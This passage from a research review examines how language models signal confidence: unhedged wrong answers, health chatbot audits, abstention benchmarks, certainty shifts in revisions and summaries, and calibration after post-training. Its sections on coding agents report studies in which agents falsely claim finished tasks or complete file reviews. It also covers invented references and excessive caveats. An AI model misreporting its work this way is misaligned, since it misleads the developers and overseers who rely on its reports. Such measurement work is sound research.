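| Underspecified | 52.0% | 27.3% | 16.4% |
| Both | 44.3% | 24.7% | 11.1% |

Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, but only 2.1% (about 11 of roughly 518) were assertive. So the typical wrong answer was a plain statement, without hedging or insistence.

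The hedges were about twice as common on wrong answers as on right ones, but they were a weak signal of error (AUROC 0.56). Discarding every hedged answer would have reduced the error rate only from 44.3% to 40.2% and would have lost some right answers.

Models hedged on 27.3% of their wrong answers when the question lacked necessary information and 22.3% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. To answer "Of which tribe was this chief?", for example, a model has to pick a chief. It could warn the reader without hedging by stating its assumption, as in "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache," or by mentioning the missing context, but only 27 of the 471 answers to underspecified questions did either.

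The five models differed in how often they hedged wrong answers. Nemotron 3 Super gave 82.5% of its wrong answers without a hedge, Gemma 3 gave 80.9%, and Gemma 4 gave 60.8%. Gemma 4, the newer Gemma model, thus hedged about twice the share of its errors that Gemma 3 did. It may also have hedged more of its right answers, in which case its hedges would be no better at indicating errors.

#### How far to trust these numbers

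The instruction in the system prompt to answer concisely probably removed some hedges, although the instruction to be accurate could have added some. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to a model that reasons more before answering.

The labels also slightly overstate how many wrong answers had no hedge. Answers with "likely" or "generally" were labeled as qualified rather than hedged, so some of the wrong answers counted as having no hedge did contain a weak one.

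Fourteen of the questions were missing their answer options. They came from multiple-choice exams and began with phrases like "Which of the following". A person would normally ask for the options, but the models answered 61 of the 70 complete versions anyway and got 92% of those answers wrong. These errors account for about a fifth of all wrong answers to complete questions. Without the faulty questions, the error rate on complete questions falls from 39.1% to 34.1%.

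The scoring of hedges is less solid than the final agreement suggests. The two raters' first scores had a kappa of only 0.498. They reread the definitions, scored the wording again, and agreed on all 359 answers that both had rated. Perfect agreement is unusual for a judgment of tone, so the raters may have settled on a mechanical rule, such as looking for particular words. Such a rule is easy to apply consistently but can miss doubt expressed in other ways.

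Sadi and colleagues' data show that raters can agree on a label and still be wrong. Both raters had marked replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers, although the model was only asking for more information. With help from an AI assistant, the researchers reviewed 468 replies and changed 247 labels to abstentions.

This correction was right, but it affects the headline figure. Many of the 247 removed replies contained phrases like "I'm not sure". If all of them had stayed in the data as wrong answers with hedges, the share of wrong answers without a hedge would have been about 51% instead of 75.3%. Comparisons with other studies therefore depend on how each study treats requests for clarification.

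The study also can't show whether the models' wording matched their internal confidence, because the service that ran them returned no probabilities and the researchers dropped a planned test that would have asked the same questions repeatedly. Nearly a quarter of the questions targeted popular misconceptions, so some of the errors may have been wrong answers the models were confident in, which Yona, Geva and Matias call "honest mistakes".

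The general pattern, that models rarely hedge, is easier to trust than the percentages. No plausible correction to the percentages would show that these models hedge habitually, and Yona, Aharoni and Geva also found that none of their five models hedged when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty. The pattern doesn't establish how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 hedges when it is wrong.

#### A system built to hedge

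A model's hedges can be more informative than this if developers design for it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tests a question-answering system that marks claims from the model's own knowledge with "as far as I know". These are the shares of such claims that were right, by wording and by the model that wrote the answer:

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
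| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| None of these | 58.7% | 61.1% |

The ranking is sensible for both models, so a reader could learn something from the choice of phrase. But even in a system built to express doubt, the Qwen model used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers, compared with 29% for the Llama model.

### Health answers from consumer chatbots

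Audits of consumer chatbots come closer to everyday use because they test the products people use. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all areas prone to misinformation. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), two experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and another 19.6% highly problematic.

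The publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, describes the chatbots' answers as consistently confident, with few caveats or disclaimers. The chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and non-traditional cancer therapies, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

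The description "few caveats" needs some qualification. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that 44 of Gemini's 50 answers included a caveat or disclaimer recommending a medical expert. These descriptions can both be true because advice to see a doctor is not a hedge. For example, "Stem cell injections repair cartilage. Talk to your doctor before starting treatment" contains a disclaimer but states the medical claim without qualification.

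Sadi and colleagues found a similar split in a separate part of their study. They asked the same five open models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia. When the user gave no identity, 90.8% of the answers contained a safety caveat, whereas the models hedged fewer than a quarter of their factual errors. The models can add warnings unprompted, but they do so much more often when a topic sounds dangerous than when their answer is unreliable. Counting both safety caveats and hedges as "caution" would hide this difference.

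In Tiller and colleagues' audit, open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. Researchers like short questions with one correct answer because they are easy to mark, but a test with only such questions may miss many of the confident errors people get when they ask for advice.

The audit is weak evidence about chatbots at the end of 2026, because the answers were already more than a year old when it came out and the researchers chose topics on which misinformation is common. It also describes the tone only in general terms, without counting hedges in right and wrong answers.

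Newer health audits mostly measure accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. Four came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. These results look much better than those of the 2025 audit, but the two audits don't show how much chatbots improved, because a wrist injury attracts less misinformation than stem cells or diets.

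References can also make an answer sound more certain than it should. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that Claude gave no specific references for 70% of questions about rosacea, a skin condition. The other two models consistently gave references, but many didn't exist. The share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek. Counting hedges and boosters would miss the authority that an invented reference adds to an answer.

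### Declining to answer

For current frontier models, the most useful public evidence is about abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The models have no web search. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining costs nothing, so a model that knows when to stay silent does better than one that guesses. Their hallucination rate uses only the questions that a model didn't get fully right:

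hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of all answers that are false. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81% on the other 61%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61).

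The same kind of arithmetic works for newer models on the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate and may not add up to 100:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025 test) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
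| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025 test) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026 test) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026 test) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's, but when the two models answered, they were wrong about equally often. Haiku declined to answer much more often and answered far fewer questions correctly. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that a reader can trust the answers a model gives.

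In 2025, the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100) was 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of just 4%.

Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model more willing to admit ignorance. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current test, but the figures in the table imply a hallucination rate of roughly 70%, meaning that it usually gave a wrong answer when it lacked the full one. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, ranked first in accuracy but 15th in avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

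A new version of a model can decline to answer less often than the previous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 on the public AA-Omniscience questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and the net score barely changed. That change is bad for anyone who can't check the answers, though some users would welcome it.

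Models were invited to abstain in all of these cases. The prompt in the 2025 test included an instruction to be clear if they didn't know the answer, because this was better than getting it wrong. Few people include that instruction when they ask a question, so models probably guess more in ordinary use than they do here.

The test also leaves almost no room for hedges, because it asks for "JUST the answer (no explanation)", and the scoring rules discourage some of them. For example, the grader is instructed to count as not attempted a reply that denies knowing who proposed a famous thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of whom is correct. For a reader, such a reply is better than a bare refusal and much better than a wrong name stated without a hedge.

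Developers' own hallucination rates are hard to use for a different reason. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement that the model's stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. Astra's rate is far lower than Sol's in both versions. But a rate like this can fall because a model knows more or because it declines to answer more often, and it doesn't measure how confident the remaining errors sound.

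OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to add excessive or judgmental caveats when responding to harmless requests. This change concerns sensitive topics and needless warnings, so it is consistent with either more or less hedging of doubtful facts.

None of these tests measures how often a current frontier model hedges its right and wrong answers when nobody has mentioned uncertainty. The comparison of 15 frontier models in *ConfidenceBench* measured elicited confidence, and Liu and Cohan told GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) criticizes the field for tending to study hedging, stated confidence and abstention separately, and often on few models. The missing measurement matters because a model could be excellent at declining to answer when invited to and still never write "I'm not sure" on its own.

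### Contested questions

Some factual questions have no settled answer, so a researcher can't just count confident errors. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test for these cases. One language model, the auditor, looks for topics on which another model presents disputed claims as fact. It chooses a topic, writes natural questions such as "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?", and checks whether the answers contain any hedge. The auditor may not ask for certainty or forbid hedges, so the confidence it measures is unprompted.

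The audit flags a topic if the share of answers without a hedge is significantly above 33%. This threshold is based on the debatable assumption that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of the time on contested topics. People may argue about a question on which most specialists agree, and a plain answer could then be appropriate. The cause of the Bronze Age collapse, one of the suggested topics, seems a better test because specialists disagree about it. A fairer threshold would depend on how divided the specialists are.

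An auditor that tests enough topics will also find some that cross the threshold by chance. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of these false alarms among the flagged topics, which makes the list more reliable. But the list still can't be used to estimate how often a model sounds too sure, because the auditor searches for the worst cases.

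## Unprompted confidence in revising, summarising and progress reports

People also use language models to revise drafts, summarize studies, and write code and report on the result. Researchers can compare the model's text in these tasks with a record, such as the original paragraph or a log of the commands the model ran. Without style instructions, whether the text sounds more or less confident than the record depends on the task and the model. The newest GPT versions add doubts to a paper when they prepare it for peer review. Most models make research findings sound firmer or broader when they rewrite them, and coding agents often claim to have done work they haven't done.

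### Revising a paper

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight GPT versions and four other models each revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. The papers all appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they were written without a chatbot's help. In the main prompt, the researchers said that the paper was going to a top conference and asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review".

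Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked each sentence of the revisions against the original paragraph and counted the qualifications that the original didn't support. These included statements about what the results do not show, new doubts, and vague restrictions such as "in the evaluated settings". In a test with planted sentences, it flagged 97% of the unsupported qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences.

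The authors' originals contained 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words. The revisions contained the following numbers per 100 words:

| Model | Asked to withstand peer review | Asked only to polish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 0.02 |
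| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The increase in added qualifications is clear from GPT-5.5 on, and GPT-6 Astra added about three times as many as its predecessor. At that rate, an average 128-word paragraph gains more than one qualification. All GPT versions from 5.1 on used high reasoning effort, so a change in that setting can't explain the later rise. Claude and DeepSeek added almost none.

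By an automatic count, Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1.0%. It softened another 38%, compared with 8–17% for the four models from other developers.

The main prompt practically tells the model to expect criticism, so it is not a default condition. The request to polish the paragraph is much closer to one, and it made the effect disappear in all 12 models. Polishing also added no doubts when the prompt mentioned a top conference.

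Astra also added qualifications when the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph and didn't mention peer review. It added 0.61 per 100 words, compared with 0.77 in a simultaneous rerun of the main prompt. A request to maximize the chance of acceptance had much less effect than either prompt. The effect seems to depend mainly on whether the prompt asks the model to check the claims.

Astra can also be cautious without such a request when it has to interpret results itself. In a second task, the models received a list of a paper's methods and results, without the authors' interpretations, and wrote new paragraphs from it. The prompt named a top conference but didn't mention review. Astra's discussion paragraphs contained 0.98 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, and every paragraph had at least one. The other 11 models ranged from 0 to 0.22 per 100 words. The papers' original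 discussions had 0.38, partly because the authors knew about limitations that weren't on the list.

#### Was the caution justified?

A qualification that the paragraph doesn't support may still be right if the rest of the paper supports it, so two PhD students compared Astra's revisions with the full papers. They used revisions from the prompt that produced the most qualifications, which asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

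The two students agreed that Astra had retracted 18 of the 58 claims they checked. Both judged 13 of these retractions warranted and only one unnecessary. In one of the warranted cases, the authors had attributed a result to the length of the input without separating length from other differences between the datasets. The automatic count had marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted, so the rate of 7.9% may well be too high.

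Astra saw only one paragraph of each paper, so it couldn't have known which claims the evidence supported. Its doubts were mostly right because many of the claims it changed were too strong. Both students judged 20 of these claims overstated or contradicted by the paper, and only four fully supported, so those four changes were unnecessary. The same habit would probably do more harm to papers with more careful claims.

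The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, 36 from Astra and the rest from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A redundant qualification was not wrong but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the original already contained a similar hedge.

Four other PhD students found these Astra revisions harder to read than its polished versions and rated the authors' apparent certainty lower, at 3.38 out of 5 instead of 4.35. Four readers are too few to generalize from. Two AI reviewers, by contrast, scored the cautious revisions higher. When Liao and colleagues had a model remove only the added qualifications, the AI reviewers' overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. An author who uses such a reviewer to choose between drafts could end up with a paper full of caveats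 that readers don't need.

The models also differed in how they responded to actual criticism. In one test, each model reviewed a paragraph and then revised it to address its own review. After one round, the three newest GPT versions had retracted 11–25% of the original claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%.

### Rewriting and summarizing research

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both increases and decreases in certainty, so it could detect removed hedges, which a count of added doubts would miss. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports in response to simple prompts like an ordinary user's. They also rewrote the findings as *New York Times* news and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain.

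In one example, an X-ray report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. When the small model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the report, it dropped the hedge and attributed the finding to the disease. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase could start treating the wrong condition.

Even plain paraphrasing changed the apparent certainty of 37.5–64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Across paraphrases and news versions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often. People agreed only weakly with one another when comparing certainty, but the judge was closer to their consensus than the average person was.

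The same model can err in opposite directions on different tasks. These are the shares of texts that became more or less certain for two larger models:

| Model | Task | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | News version of a finding | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Paraphrase of an X-ray sentence | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | News version of a finding | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Paraphrase of an X-ray sentence | 17.4% | 10.0% |

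In news versions, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, but in X-ray paraphrases it raised certainty nearly six times as often as it lowered it. The news prompt specifies a style, so the X-ray figures are better evidence of default behavior.

Small changes can also accumulate. After Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the X-ray sentences once, 20% sounded more certain than the originals. That share rose to 40% after it paraphrased its own output four more times.

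#### Conclusions that become too broad

A summary can keep every hedge and still claim too much by extending a result to more people or situations than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this error in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole group, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

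One trial found that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This wording omits the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a general claim about safety.

The simplest prompt just asked for a summary, which makes it a good default condition. Another prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. In a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20% of the originals had a broad conclusion. The shares for the summaries were much higher:

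| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. But Liao and colleagues found that a request for accuracy made GPT-6 Astra more cautious, so similar requests can have opposite effects on different models and tasks.

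Claude's summaries were the closest to the originals overall, and none of the three Claude versions showed a statistically significant difference from them. That doesn't prove Claude preserved the scope of the findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a broad conclusion in 40% of its summaries, twice the share in the originals, and the difference only just missed significance.

Human experts can summarise research without broadening its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 full medical articles and compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original articles in this respect.

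These figures measure departures from the source. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as a broadening, although many readers would hardly notice it. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, so some of them may have been true.

There seems to be no direct replication with 2026 models. The closest test is by Belem and colleagues, who also had their five models paraphrase, simplify and summarize 500 academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the matched claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This supports the general finding, but the test measures certainty rather than scope, and nobody has checked the claim-matching method against human judgments.

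Models may overgeneralize partly because they misread the original. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpret claims like "parental warmth is protective" more broadly than scientists may intend. A model that takes such a claim to cover nearly everyone could easily write that in its summary.

#### Abstracts that already claim too much

Abstracts may not be a safe standard for summaries. In Thelwall (2026), *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, the open model GPT-OSS 120B rated how strongly 14,149 articles stated their main result in different sections. The abstract made a stronger claim than the discussion in six of the eight journals, with the humanities and social sciences journals as the exceptions.

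A model given only the abstract could therefore match its tone exactly and still sound more confident than the paper as a whole. However, Thelwall didn't test any summaries, and relied on one model's ratings without checking them against human readers. All the journals came from one publisher.

Machine learning abstracts have become less cautious. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. Models may have removed some of these hedges, but the timing alone is weak evidence. Thelwall cites a study that found hedging in the journal *Science* declined between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

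#### Too cautious and too confident in one answer

A single answer can contain both errors. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked six systems whether anyone had studied them. The systems could search only for earlier papers, so the correct answer was no. In a separate session, each system had to answer yes or no from the papers it had found.

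GPT-6 Astra labelled 98% of the questions unstudied when it had to choose, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across the six systems, this gap ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points. A typical ordinary answer acknowledged that the question was open but credited earlier work with answering most of it.

The gap partly reflects the forced choice, since "partly studied" can be a reasonable answer to an open question. But in 43 cases the systems described a cited paper as answering the question almost completely, and 34 of these descriptions overstated what the paper had covered. When the systems checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions. Overconfidence about the earlier papers therefore made their ordinary answers too hesitant about the new question.

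When someone had already answered the question and the system had the relevant paper, 88–100% of the ordinary answers said so plainly, so the system isn't reluctant to commit in general. Zyskind also compared 22 models given the same papers and found that the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but tended to have larger gaps.

### Predicting success

A model's claims about its competence include predictions about its own work. Researchers usually get these predictions by asking the model for a probability of success, so their studies measure elicited confidence.

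Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Failing at some jobs helped only some models make better choices. In a second test, Barkan and colleagues offered the models nine jobs in a row, chosen so that each model could do half of them. A model gained $1 if it succeeded at a job it accepted and lost $1 if it failed. After eight offers, with feedback on every job they had accepted, all the models still predicted a success rate above 50%. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the offers, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before.

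Predictions about longer tasks can be much further off. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as editing files and running commands. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success at several points:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After the work |
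|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The final estimates were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Confidence fell during the work, and Claude's dropped below its true success rate, but confidence fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed. The estimates rose again when the second agent saw a finished solution. This may have been because the code looked plausible, although the prompts at that stage were also different.

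For comparison, Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its final estimate. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so the prompt made the model less confident but no better at telling them apart. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, but with only 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

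### Reporting finished work

The best evidence of unprompted competence claims comes from the reports that coding agents write when they stop working. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports from real sessions with developers against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

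In one session, a developer complained that some database tables were missing. The agent changed the code, then reported the change and said the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table.

That case is typical. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated the success of the task. Others misreported what the agent had observed or gave a faulty technical explanation.

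The 37% comes from ordinary use, and the researchers didn't prompt the agents to claim anything. But Yang and colleagues had no control condition, so we can't tell how much a different instruction would have changed the reports. The 37% is also a share of reports rather than claims, so a report with one bad claim among twenty still counts towards it.

#### Claiming to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran a more controlled test. Twelve models had to review a set of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to process, and the agents were free to read them all. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, which called for a statement about what they had covered but not a claim that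 they had covered everything.

The agents left at least one file unread in 68% of the 1,140 runs. This is how their reports described those incomplete reviews, for four of the models and overall:

| Model | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
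| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok rarely made a false claim, but it usually did not mention the gap, so the reader was still misled. A test that counted only explicit claims would make Grok look far more reliable than it was. Other models might also have made fewer false claims and left out more gaps if they had not been asked about scope.

The standard was lenient, because an agent got credit for a file if it had seen just one line found only in that file. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

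Smyth and colleagues also compared agents that had to delegate part of the review to other agents with agents that had to do it all themselves. Delegation increased the number of files read, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Some of the false claims may have come from the helper agents. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without checking them.

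#### What the laboratories report

Developers now track how often models overstate their success in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding, and Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for false claims of completion, according to Smyth and colleagues.

Some of the laboratories' results look much better than those of the file reviews. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the independent file-review test, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a low rate of dishonest code summaries doesn't guarantee honest reports about other work.

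#### False claims and honest mistakes

The errors in these reports mostly make the work look better than it was. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents had to build or improve other agents. Nine of their final reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. Agents therefore seem much more trustworthy when they admit that work is unfinished than when they claim to have finished it.

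An agent can wrongly claim success while accurately reporting what it saw. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that in 59% of failed attempts by ten models, the agent's own tests had passed. An agent in that position may be right that "all tests pass" but wrong that "the task is complete". Its mistake resembles a confident wrong answer to a factual question, whereas claiming to have read an unopened file contradicts the agent's own records.

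False reports are much rarer in some tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of models and coding tools small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. Most combinations had no runs out of 12 in which they took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and the worst two had two each. A small job gives an agent much less tedious work to skip than a review of many files does, so the rate in any one test may depend as much on the length of the task as on the model.

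## Where the default comes from in training

Pre-training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, which the model fills with plausible guesses. Post-training then makes its confidence a less reliable indicator of its accuracy, and probably makes it hedge less because raters dislike hedged text. Most experiments on these causes measured probabilities or the confidence models reported when asked, so their effect on the wording of ordinary answers is partly inferred.

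### Guesses from pre-training

A base model learns which text is likely, and likely text can be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this produces false statements even if the training text contains none. They compare writing with a simpler task, in which the model sorts an equal mix of valid and invalid statements by treating every statement above a certain probability as valid. The two error rates obey this inequality:

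error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements / invalid statements) − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the cutoff, and pre-training tends to make it small.

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, which the training text never mentions. The only valid replies are the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are wrong. If the training text rarely contains "I don't know", the model cannot tell the right date from the others. Its error rate in sorting valid replies from wrong ones is then close to 50%, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

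For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others the text left out. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

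The proof is about whether statements are true, but it also suggests why a guess can sound confident. A model that spreads its probability over 365 dates still has to write one of them, and books and obituaries usually give birthdays without hedging. The model can therefore state a date plainly even though it gave that date a very low probability.

Base models, however, don't seem to favor boosters. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, one also trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

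The first two models used more hedges than boosters, but the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, though its chat versions had gone through both kinds of training. These results are mostly about elicited confidence, because Zhou and colleagues used the same prompts as in their main test.

### What post-training and the chat format add

Chat models differ from base models in their training and also in their input, which a chat template divides into turns. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense separated the two. They took six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and gave each one multiple-choice questions from MMLU in three versions. They read the models' confidence from the probabilities of the four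 options. These are the averages over the six models:

| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with the chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training raised the calibration error by about 13 percentage points, and the chat format added about 3 more. The total increase ranged from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 points for Gemma 3 4B, so the details of a developer's training probably matter a lot. Accuracy also improved, which means the models didn't become worse calibrated by forgetting facts.

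Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence in each option in three ways. In the first, the models judged whether the option was true, and the probability of the word "true" was the confidence score. In the other two, they gave a percentage or picked a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The post-trained versions were worse calibrated than the base models with every method. The effect of the chat format was less consistent, and with the first method it reduced the calibration error for three of the six models. There is therefore much stronger evidence that post-training harms calibration than that the chat format does.

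#### More confidence in its own answers

A second experiment tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers put the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was. The table shows how much higher its confidence was when the answer appeared to be its own:

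| Method | Average of the six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +11.2 points |
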